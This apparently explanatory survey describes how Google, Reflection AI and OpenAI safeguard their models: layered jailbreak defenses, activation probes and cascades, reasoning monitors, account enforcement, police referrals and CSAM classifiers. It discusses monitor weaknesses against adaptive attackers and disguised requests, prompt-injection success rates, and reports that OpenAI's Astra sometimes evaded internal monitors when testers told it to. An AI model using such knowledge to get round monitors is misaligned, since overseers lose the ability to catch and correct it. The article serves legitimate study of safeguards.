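2. In the second, specific internal components detect inputs that merely look harmless.
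3. The third monitors the model's reasoning continuously and interrupts a conversation that becomes problematic.

The first layer could catch a dangerous request spread over several messages, which Microsoft's check on prompts may miss. The second layer sounds like activation probes, although the article does not use that term.

Punto Informatico also reports that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier models, and that in Google's tests it followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails 0.7% of the time. An attacker can try repeatedly, however. If each attempt independently had a 0.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also depends on which attacks Google tested, and real attackers may find more effective ones.

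Another monitor reads Argon's actions and written reasoning in real time when the model works as an agent, and tries to block violations before they happen. Unlike the jailbreak layers, it is meant to catch an agent pursuing a task in ways its user did not intend. The monitor depends on readable reasoning, which helps explain Google's earlier interest in whether Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was readable.

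On October 28, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted the model's cybersecurity capabilities in particular. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, had a new Gemini entry dated November 5, but none of the entries added since Argon's was for Carbon. The detailed account of Argon's safeguards therefore covered a model that was no longer Google's strongest.

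### What Google tells cloud customers

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes the safeguards available to businesses that build on Gemini, including which ones they can change. The model's own training and a set of filters that customers can't adjust provide basic protection. Customers can also write system instructions, which tell the model how to behave and which topics to avoid, and set thresholds for common types of harm.

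Google recommends using Gemini itself as a filter for complex or nuanced concerns that the other layers might miss, or that depend on context. In this setup, called a prompted classifier, the customer instructs a Gemini model to judge whether a text is acceptable.

The hospital in the earlier example could use this for its nurses' questions about self-harm. It could instruct Gemini to allow questions about preventing self-harm from logged-in staff and to be much more careful with patients. But the hospital would have to run a second model on every exchange, which would add cost and delay, and test for itself how often that model was wrong.

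Google Cloud's *safety overview* also describes Model Armor, a product for businesses that screens for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data and malware. For example, a hospital could use it to keep patients' details from leaking.

These guides help customers build safer products, but they don't explain how Google itself looks for people trying to build weapons. A customer's thresholds cover common types of harm, while the safeguards in the Deep Think card concern rare and extreme misuse.

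### What stayed undisclosed, and until when

Google disclosed different safeguards at different times, and in one respect the record became thinner before it improved.

| | Deep Think card, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | Argon documents, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time safeguards | Unspecified "interventions" | Query and input filters that Google "may" use | Three layers against jailbreaks |
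| Offline monitoring and human review | Two tiers, with CBRN specialists among the reviewers | No description | A short section on monitoring after launch |
| Action against accounts | Possible after human review | No description | Included in the same short section |
| Tests of the safeguards | Red teaming, without results | Red teaming, without results | Eight pages on coverage and robustness, and a 0.7% figure for prompt injection |

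By August 2025, Google had disclosed that it used offline monitoring and human review. It did not explain in either 2025 document how its real-time safeguards work. It began to do so in January 2026 with *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which described ways to monitor the prompts that users send. Both 2025 documents also omit the detection rate, the false positive rate, the success rate of jailbreaks against the deployed safeguards, the number of conversations Google's reviewers read and the number of accounts it disabled.

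Google gave one explicit reason for withholding information. In the Deep Think card, it said it was not disclosing the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". These threat models describe how someone might carry out an attack and which steps are hardest. The reason is a good one, because an attacker could use a list of the steps where Gemini helps most.

That reason may not explain the other omissions. An attacker would learn very little from knowing that a classifier checks the model's answers, or how many accounts Google has disabled. Google did not explain why it left these out. The framework mentions confidentiality and proprietary information, but as limits on what Google shares with governments. OpenAI faced similar risks but published the detection rate of its biology monitor for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two weeks before Google released Deep Think.

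## Google: the activation probes that watch Gemini prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described activation probes they built to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They wrote that their findings informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Harmful requests about cyberattacks are hard to filter because they look like useful ones. A security engineer who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may use the same words as someone planning an attack. A filter that reacted to vocabulary would block people who defend networks and some ordinary programmers.

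### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. These numbers depend on both the token and the text before it, so the word "exploit" has different activations in a question about a security patch and in a plan to rob a bank. A probe learns which patterns in the numbers go with harmful requests.

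Reading activations takes very little extra computation because the model already computes them to write its answer. A second language model would have to process the whole conversation again, which could double the cost if it were about as capable as the first, according to Kramár and colleagues.

The simplest design is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for that token, and averages the scores over the prompt:

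score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation of token j, and w is the list of weights. If an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1, 0.5 and 2, the token would score 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers. The probe adds a constant to the average token score, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value is above a threshold.

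To train a probe, researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on them, and adjust the probe's weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The model doesn't change. Google's team read activations from a single layer, halfway through Gemini, and used only about 3,200 training examples.

Google's work built on research at Anthropic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation.

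### Finding a few bad words in a very long prompt

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects. A harmful request may take up only one sentence of such a prompt.

Suppose a linear probe scores each token in a 10,000-token prompt and averages the scores. Twenty adjacent tokens make up a harmful request and score 4 each, and the other 9,980 score −1. The average is (20 × 4 − 9,980) / 10,000 = −0.99, close to the −1 of a harmless prompt, so if the probe flags only averages above zero, it misses the request. In Google's tests, the averaging linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

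A probe that uses the highest token score instead of the average gets 4 and catches the request. But it also gets 4 for a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score 4. Using the highest average over ten neighboring tokens solves both problems. The harmful passage still scores 4, while the highest-scoring window around the stray token gets (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5.

| Prompt of 10,000 tokens | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
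|---|---|---|---|
| 20 adjacent tokens score 4, the rest −1 | −0.99 (missed) | 4 (flagged) | 4 (flagged) |
| One stray token scores 4, the rest −1 | −1.00 (passes) | 4 (false alarm) | −0.5 (passes) |

The designs that Google compared are more elaborate versions of these three ideas. An attention probe keeps the average but lets some tokens count for more. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers yⱼ. From this list it computes a score for the token, vⱼ = v · yⱼ, and a weight, aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ), where v and q are lists that the probe learned in training. The result is a weighted average:

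score = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

A probe usually has several pairs of v and q, known as heads, and adds up their results.

If a head gave each of the 20 harmful tokens 150 times the weight of the others, the average in the example would rise to 0.16, just enough to flag the prompt. But in a prompt of a million tokens, the same 20 tokens would leave the average at about −0.99. The plain attention probe failed in this way in Google's tests. It missed 88% of the long attacks, though it flagged none of the very long harmless prompts. The researchers say at one point that the probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but their results contradict this.

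MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, drops the average. Each head h takes its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maximums:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Extra text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, but each added token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One MultiMax probe flagged 8% of the very long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

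The team chose a third design for most of its further tests, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest one:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the very long harmless prompts. It is a little less protected against stray tokens than the table suggests, because a stray token that also gets a large weight can still dominate its window.

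As an alternative, Google tried training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts. The results were slightly better, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations take up so much memory. With 5,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt would fill 10 gigabytes.

Running an attention probe on long prompts takes far fewer computing resources than training it on them, because each head needs to store only its current average A and the sum of its weights. When a new token arrives with score v and weight a, the probe adds a to the sum, giving Z, and updates the average to A + (a/Z)(v − A). The work per token stays the same however long the prompt gets.

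The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and found one close to MultiMax, which it had not been shown. Its final design did about as well as the rolling-mean probe. Late in the search, AlphaEvolve added comments to the programs about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers think this was probably because one of their prompts had asked for a crazy idea.

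### When the probe asks Gemini for a second opinion

As a prompted classifier, Gemini copes better with unfamiliar kinds of text than a probe does, but costs far more. Google's team combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, Gemini decides.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the cascade treats the prompt as harmful.

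With τ₁ at −0.7 and τ₂ at 3, an ordinary prompt that scores −1 would pass, and the harmful prompt from the example would be flagged immediately. The harmless prompt with the stray token scores −0.5, so it would go to Gemini, which would probably classify it as harmless.

To choose the thresholds, the team started with Gemini classifying every prompt and calculated how much error each avoided Gemini call would add. They then gave the probe the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, at each step taking from whichever end added less error. Sometimes the error fell because the probe correctly classified a prompt that Gemini had misclassified, so a cascade can be more accurate than its language model alone.

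If a prompt scores above τ₂, the probe flags it without confirmation from Gemini. A company especially worried about blocking innocent users could set τ₂ so high that no prompt would score above it, and Gemini would then have to confirm every flag.

### How Google tested the probes

The team used nine sets of test prompts, four harmless and five harmful. The harmless sets contained ordinary coding requests, security questions that resemble attacks, longer conversations about security, and coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful sets contained short requests, conversations that turn malicious over several messages, requests placed inside large amounts of code, known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had disguised.

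No prompt appeared in both training and testing, and the test prompts deliberately differed in kind from the training prompts. For example, the ordinary traffic came from one Google product in training and a different one in testing. This is a fairer test than most because real users also send prompts the developers did not anticipate.

To compare classifiers on a single number, the team took a weighted average of the nine error rates. They gave each rate of missed attacks a weight of 5, each false positive rate on attack-like security questions or conversations a weight of 2, and each false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. They weighted ordinary traffic most heavily because attacks are rare. A rise of one percentage point in a false positive rate on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as a rise of ten points in the rate of missed attacks in one set.

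| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
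| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The rolling-mean probe performed nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It was clearly worse at detecting conversations that turn malicious over several messages, perhaps because its training data included only 41 such conversations.

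In one place, the researchers write that a variant of the rolling-mean probe "outperforms all LLMs", but their results give that variant an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The weighted errors are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to all nine published rates gives about 4.2% for the rolling-mean probe instead of 2.64%, so it is safer to use the weighted errors as a rough ranking than as measurements.

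Even the ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When the team gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5, the rolling-mean probe scored better than Pro and much better than Flash. But at the threshold that suited that weighting, the probe missed 17% of short attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones. The team had started with a weight of 1 and raised it because the probes were missing too many attacks.

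If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, only about 1.3% of the prompts flagged by the rolling-mean probe would be attacks, which is a good reason not to block prompts based on the probe alone.

### Does the cascade really beat Gemini?

A cascade of the rolling-mean probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone while sending Flash fewer than 10% of the prompts. The researchers put the share at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They estimate that the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, which fits the lower share better. Running the probe on a million prompts would cost less than 100 calls to Flash.

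The error bars are wide, though. A probe's training starts from random numbers, which affect how good the probe turns out to be. The team trained each design 100 times, kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts, and estimated how much the result would vary if they repeated the process. In these simulated repeats, the rolling-mean probe beat the linear and plain attention probes more than 99% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time.

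The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most settings of the cascades. The researchers also chose the cascade's best setting using the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it is, although they don't think this is a problem. There is good evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash for a small fraction of the cost, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

Some of the test sets were small, too. The false positive rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests that there were only 61 of them, so one more false alarm would raise the rate by more than a percentage point.

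The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.4% against 8.7%), but twice as many of the newly disguised requests (42% against 21%). The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense, and cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

The Google researchers admit other limits. Their probes read only one layer of Gemini, while researchers at Anthropic had begun combining many. They studied only cyberattacks in depth, although they also tried their designs with Gemma 2, a small open Google model, on public datasets about topics such as ethics and news. On those datasets, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design. The new designs seem to help mainly when real prompts differ from the training data.

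The team also tested only prompts, so the study can't show whether a probe would detect harmful content in an answer Gemini had begun to write. Google may since have overcome this limitation with Gemini 4 Argon, whose reasoning it also monitors.

### What Google left out

Kramár and colleagues published formulas, training settings and pseudocode, enough for another company to build similar probes for its own model. They wrote much less about the probes Google deployed. They did not say which Gemini products or model versions use the probes, whether the deployed design is one of those in the study, what thresholds it uses, or what share of real prompts the probes flag.

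The largest gap is what happens after the probe flags a prompt. The study mentions only that Google "can run a misuse mitigation" instead of letting the model continue. This could be a refusal, a warning, a check by a larger model or a note for human reviewers. Depending on the mitigation, a user whose harmless question triggers the probe might see an error message or never find out.

It isn't clear whether Google uses a cascade in its products either. The research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) said that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe. But Google's researchers reported deploying probes and presented the cascade only as an experiment.

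How an operator runs a probe matters as much as the probe's formula. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on a live model, and the library's settings show what the operator has to decide. A probe can run "inline", where it can stop the model before the next token, or separately, where it adds no delay but can only observe. If an inline probe takes too long, the operator must choose between letting the text through unchecked and blocking it. Google could have made any of these choices with the probes in its study.

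A probe also needs a rule for turning scores into alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) covers the gap between predicting well in a test and raising valid alarms in use. An alarm might apply to a token, a message or a whole conversation, and a false positive rate means something different for each. Model updates are another difficulty because a new version may represent the same text with different numbers. Google did not describe how it checks or retrains its probes when Gemini changes.

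### Reflection AI's probe for every token

In November 2026, researchers at Reflection AI described a probe that covers some of what Google's study left for later. The Iris Cyber Probe monitors the company's Beam model and scores every token of the user's messages and of Beam's reasoning, answers and tool calls (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*).

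The probe takes activations from one layer of Beam and reduces each token's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64. It then updates a 128-number running summary of the conversation and computes a harm score from that summary. This lets the probe score a token in the context of everything before it without reprocessing the earlier text. Google's rolling-mean probe combines scores from only ten neighboring tokens at a time, although Gemini's activations already carry some information from earlier text.

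The two teams also labeled their training data differently. Google used one label for a whole prompt or conversation. Reflection divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label more than a million of them. When a model refuses a harmful request, the request is labeled harmful and the refusal harmless. A probe that learns this difference can flag the request and then let the refusal through.

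Reflection tested this choice by training otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels. The probe trained on chunk labels was much better at finding the harmful part of a conversation, but slightly worse at telling whether a conversation contained anything harmful.

Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with Kimi K3, a large language model that they instructed to read the text and rate each chunk. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, then ran both on new conversations.

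| On the test conversations | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harmful content detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The difference in detection is about 20 percentage points for chunks but less than two for whole conversations. At this setting, Iris is mainly better at finding where in a conversation the harm is, which matters for stopping an agent halfway through a task. At a stricter setting, meant to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, Iris detected 80% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 detected 65%.

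The comparison gave Iris one advantage, because the same process labeled both its training data and the test data. Iris could learn from a million examples how that process assigned labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one attempt at each chunk. On single requests from a public benchmark, Iris detected 79% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 76%, but Iris also flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.9% for Kimi K3.

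Some of Iris's false alarms may not be mistakes. Most of the flagged chunks that were labeled harmless came from conversations that also had harmful ones, and many of those the researchers read appeared to be harmful. The test conversations were also harder than everyday use. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset.

Scoring every token doesn't guarantee an early warning. In 66% of the 2,828 test conversations with harmful content, Iris raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk. It raised its first alarm later in 28% and never raised one in the other 6%.

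Reflection also measured how much a probe slows a live service, which Google's study did not. The added arithmetic is negligible. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, and the probe adds about 700,000. But the servers also have to move the activations to the probe and hold back each token until its score arrives. In the test, the probe shared one of the four GPUs, the specialized chips that run Beam. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

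Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, the figure the researchers feature in their summary. But that setup uses five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. A company with many servers could presumably share one probe GPU among several copies of the model, though Reflection did not report testing this.

Reflection released the weights of Beam 1.0 on October 16, 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site. The company has published the probe's design, training settings and detailed results, along with instructions for connecting the probe to SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for serving language models. Alfano and colleagues do not say that the trained probe or its labeled data are public.

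Outsiders can download Beam's weights, so they can read its activations and train their own probes on them. They can't do this with Gemini, because Google keeps Gemini's weights private. But anyone who downloads Beam can also run it without a probe.

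## OpenAI: automated monitors, account enforcement and published classifiers

OpenAI has written less than Google's researchers about how individual detectors work, but more about how its safeguards work together, and it lets outsiders use some of its classifiers. Its systems try to stop severe misuse in biology and cybersecurity, protect children, spot users who may be planning violence, and catch the model itself taking unauthorized actions. OpenAI's response depends on the problem. It reports all the child sexual abuse material it finds, but its staff have to judge whether to contact the police about a violent message.

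### Refusals and safe completions

The first layer is the model's own training. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved toward training models to give "safe completions", helping as far as they safely can, rather than simply to comply or refuse. If a student asks how nerve agents work, the model might explain their effect on the body but leave out how to make one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's responses and actions stayed within the company's policies in difficult conversations modeled on real traffic. OpenAI ran these tests without the surrounding safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone. It also checked how often Astra refused harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

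OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. The first test used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. In the second, an automated attacker read Astra's replies and adjusted its approach, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. The second test is much harder. Astra's refusal rate on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks was 91.5%. If a model had that chance of refusing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would resist ten in a row only 41% of the time.

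### A reasoning model as the second judge

The ChatGPT agent system card gave the first full account of the next layer, a two-stage biology check. GPT-5's system card described the same design a month later.

If the topic classifier passes 95% of the dangerous content to the reasoning monitor, and the monitor catches 84% of what it receives, the two stages together catch about 80%. The model behind ChatGPT agent gave unsafe responses to about 12% of the experts' difficult prompts. If the model and the monitoring system failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would get a dangerous answer past both. The real figure could well be higher, because a jailbreak that hides a dangerous request from the model may also hide it from the monitoring system.

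In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model closely related to its second-stage judge. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download it and use it under a permissive license. Most classifiers learn what to flag from labeled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to retrain them. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a written policy along with each text, reasons about whether the text breaks it, and shows that reasoning to the developer. A gaming forum, for example, could start banning tips on cheating just by adding a sentence to its policy. OpenAI first built this approach for its own use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

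OpenAI compared the released models with its internal one on two public collections of labeled text. It used the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R). The biology monitor's 65% and 84% would give an F1 score of 73%, though its test was very different.

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 82.9% | 79.3% |
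| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The smaller version scored as well as the larger one, and both came close to the internal model. But these collections test ordinary moderation, so the scores don't measure how well any of the models would classify a question about viruses.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power, so the model suits the second stage of a cascade.

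### Finding one user behind a developer's product

Many people use OpenAI's models through products that other companies build on its API, an interface for developers. Unless the developer distinguishes between its users, OpenAI, like Microsoft, has trouble telling one misuser from thousands of ordinary customers.

OpenAI addresses this problem with safety identifiers. Each is a string that represents one end user and stays the same across requests. In the earlier example, a misuser's six flags did not stand out among about 3,000 flags from the customer's other users. With identifiers, OpenAI would see six flags on one person, compared with an average of 0.3 for everyone else.

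OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells developers to hash email addresses or usernames before sending them, which turns each into a code that doesn't reveal the original. This only partly protects privacy, because someone who already has an address may be able to hash it the same way and look for a match. The guidance also tells developers that sending identifiers makes it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the whole organization. GPT-5's system card warned that OpenAI might withdraw access from developers who refused to send identifiers after repeated requests for dangerous biological information.

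### Cybersecurity, vetted access and Astra

In cybersecurity, OpenAI combines trained refusals with real-time classifiers and offline detection. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which Google calls probes. OpenAI mentioned them in part of a sentence in its September 2026 announcement about Astra, without the formulas or error rates that Google's researchers had published in January. It also said it had widened the context its monitors consider for high-risk users and improved how its safeguards handle evidence from several conversations.

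These safeguards hinder people who defend networks, so OpenAI gives some of them separate access. It started with a small group of testers and planned to extend access through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI used Daybreak Blue access when it measured Astra's skill at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. People with ordinary access should therefore get less help with attacks than those scores imply.

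OpenAI's policy for severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) carried parts of it over into a Frontier Governance Framework for the new disclosure laws. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and outside parties test both the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The company now monitors its models across "most" internal and external uses, but the article does not specify which external uses are not monitored.

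Whenever the released version of Astra uses tools, classifiers also check its reasoning and actions for misconduct by the model itself, and stop actions that look unauthorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

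### When OpenAI tells the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT conversations as possible warnings of real violence. Employees read the conversations, and the company banned the account but decided not to contact the police (The Decoder, *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*). In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the teenager killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and acknowledged that it had considered alerting them the year before (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

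The monitoring had identified the right account and sent its conversations to human reviewers eight months before the attack. OpenAI's decision about what to do next mattered more, and Canadian politicians summoned the company's leaders to explain it.

OpenAI then promised to notify the police of credible threats even if the user gives no target or time for the violence (Engadget, *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*). This suggests that the lack of a target or time had previously counted against a referral. OpenAI had already changed some of its criteria by then, and it said that under the changed criteria it would have sent the teenager's messages to the police (*OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)).

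That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about a case whose outcome was already known, and it doesn't show how many other people the looser standard would catch. If 10,000 accounts a year met that standard, and five of their owners would otherwise attack someone, the police would get 2,000 reports for every real attacker. Many of the other reports would be about people who were angry, in distress or writing fiction. A yearly count of referrals, and of how many the police thought worth pursuing, would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's threshold is sensible.

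OpenAI's check for banned users who return under new accounts missed the teenage attacker. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban can therefore make the company lose track of a dangerous person without ending that person's access, which is a good argument for deciding at the time of the ban whether to contact the police.

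OpenAI has also tried to make Astra better at noticing danger with a feature called safety context, which gives the model safety signals from a user's other conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and the model has to recognize the pattern and calm the situation. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an update on violence prevention from October 30, 2026, so the referral rule may have changed again since February.

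### Child safety in ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff have less discretion over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI says its Child Safety Team reports every instance. The company finds known images by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators or safety teams have already identified. Hash matching can't recognize new images, so OpenAI has also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for possible new material in uploads.

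ChatGPT's image generator needs more checks because it could produce such material itself. OpenAI described three in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0. One classifier examines the written request before image generation starts, another examines any images the user supplies, and a final check examines the finished image before the user sees it.

In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT, explaining the consequences and listing sources of help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. This approach is less severe than an immediate ban and may reach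 some people before they hurt anyone.

If OpenAI knows or predicts that a ChatGPT user is under 18, Astra applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and sexual content, and refuses romantic roleplay.

### The image classifier and its model card

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for new CSAM and offered it free to vetted organizations. The classifier gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated, which can help investigators who need to know whether there is a real child to find.

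OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, with sections on its training data, tests and known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software, helped launch the classifier, so it has an interest in the release. Camille François, who works at ROOST, also co-wrote the fullest outside assessment, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Its praise therefore isn't entirely independent, but it also draws attention to the card's worst result.

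Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, which makes it hard to train a classifier on them. Some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. This combination can miss abuse if the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit, as an earlier article in Tech Policy Press explains. OpenAI instead worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that collects reports of such material, and trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

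**Offline tests.** OpenAI tested the classifier on photographs and AI-generated images, and broke down the results by estimated age, race and sex. It performed worse on images of the youngest children. The main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real traffic resembles the test images, the signal is about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image of a Black child as one of a child from another group.

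Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They point out that American racial categories don't measure what a child looks like, and that other developers' classifiers may be just as uneven, since nobody has published the figures.

OpenAI has worked on a related bias in the text moderation classifier it offers to developers. It made 69,000 artificial training examples from templates such as "X is selfish", replacing X with either a demographic group or an ordinary object. OpenAI reported that training on these examples reduced the bias to some degree. The training also raised an earlier version's score for detecting hateful text, an average of precision across different detection rates, from 0.417 to 0.551. This method would be much harder to use for abuse images, because creating artificial ones is illegal in many countries.

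**Live tests.** OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. This would save reviewers a lot of work and greatly reduce mistaken suspicion of users. But comparing flagged images can't show how many abusive images both tools missed unless reviewers also check a sample of unflagged ones.

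Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives a result from each:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators, found that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- invideo AI, a video maker, banned the user in one of every four flagged cases.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

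The first figure is a precision, the second depends partly on invideo AI's rules for banning people, and the third is a detection rate, so they can't be combined into one estimate of accuracy.

**Known limits.** OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. It also warns in the card that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abuse is rarer. For example, a classifier might detect 85% of abusive images and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. In a test where half the images are abusive, 99.9% of its flags would be right. If only one upload in 10,000 were abusive, about 8% would be. A website that planned its staffing around the first figure would have far too few people to review the false flags.

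### Why the other monitors have no such card

OpenAI has not published a comparable card for its biology or cybersecurity monitors. It started with child safety, even though companies in that field had been especially secretive. Rodriguez and colleagues cite fear of criticism and liability as a reason for the secrecy, since any honest error rate shows that a system has failed some children. ROOST adds that legal limits on handling child sexual abuse images make testing difficult.

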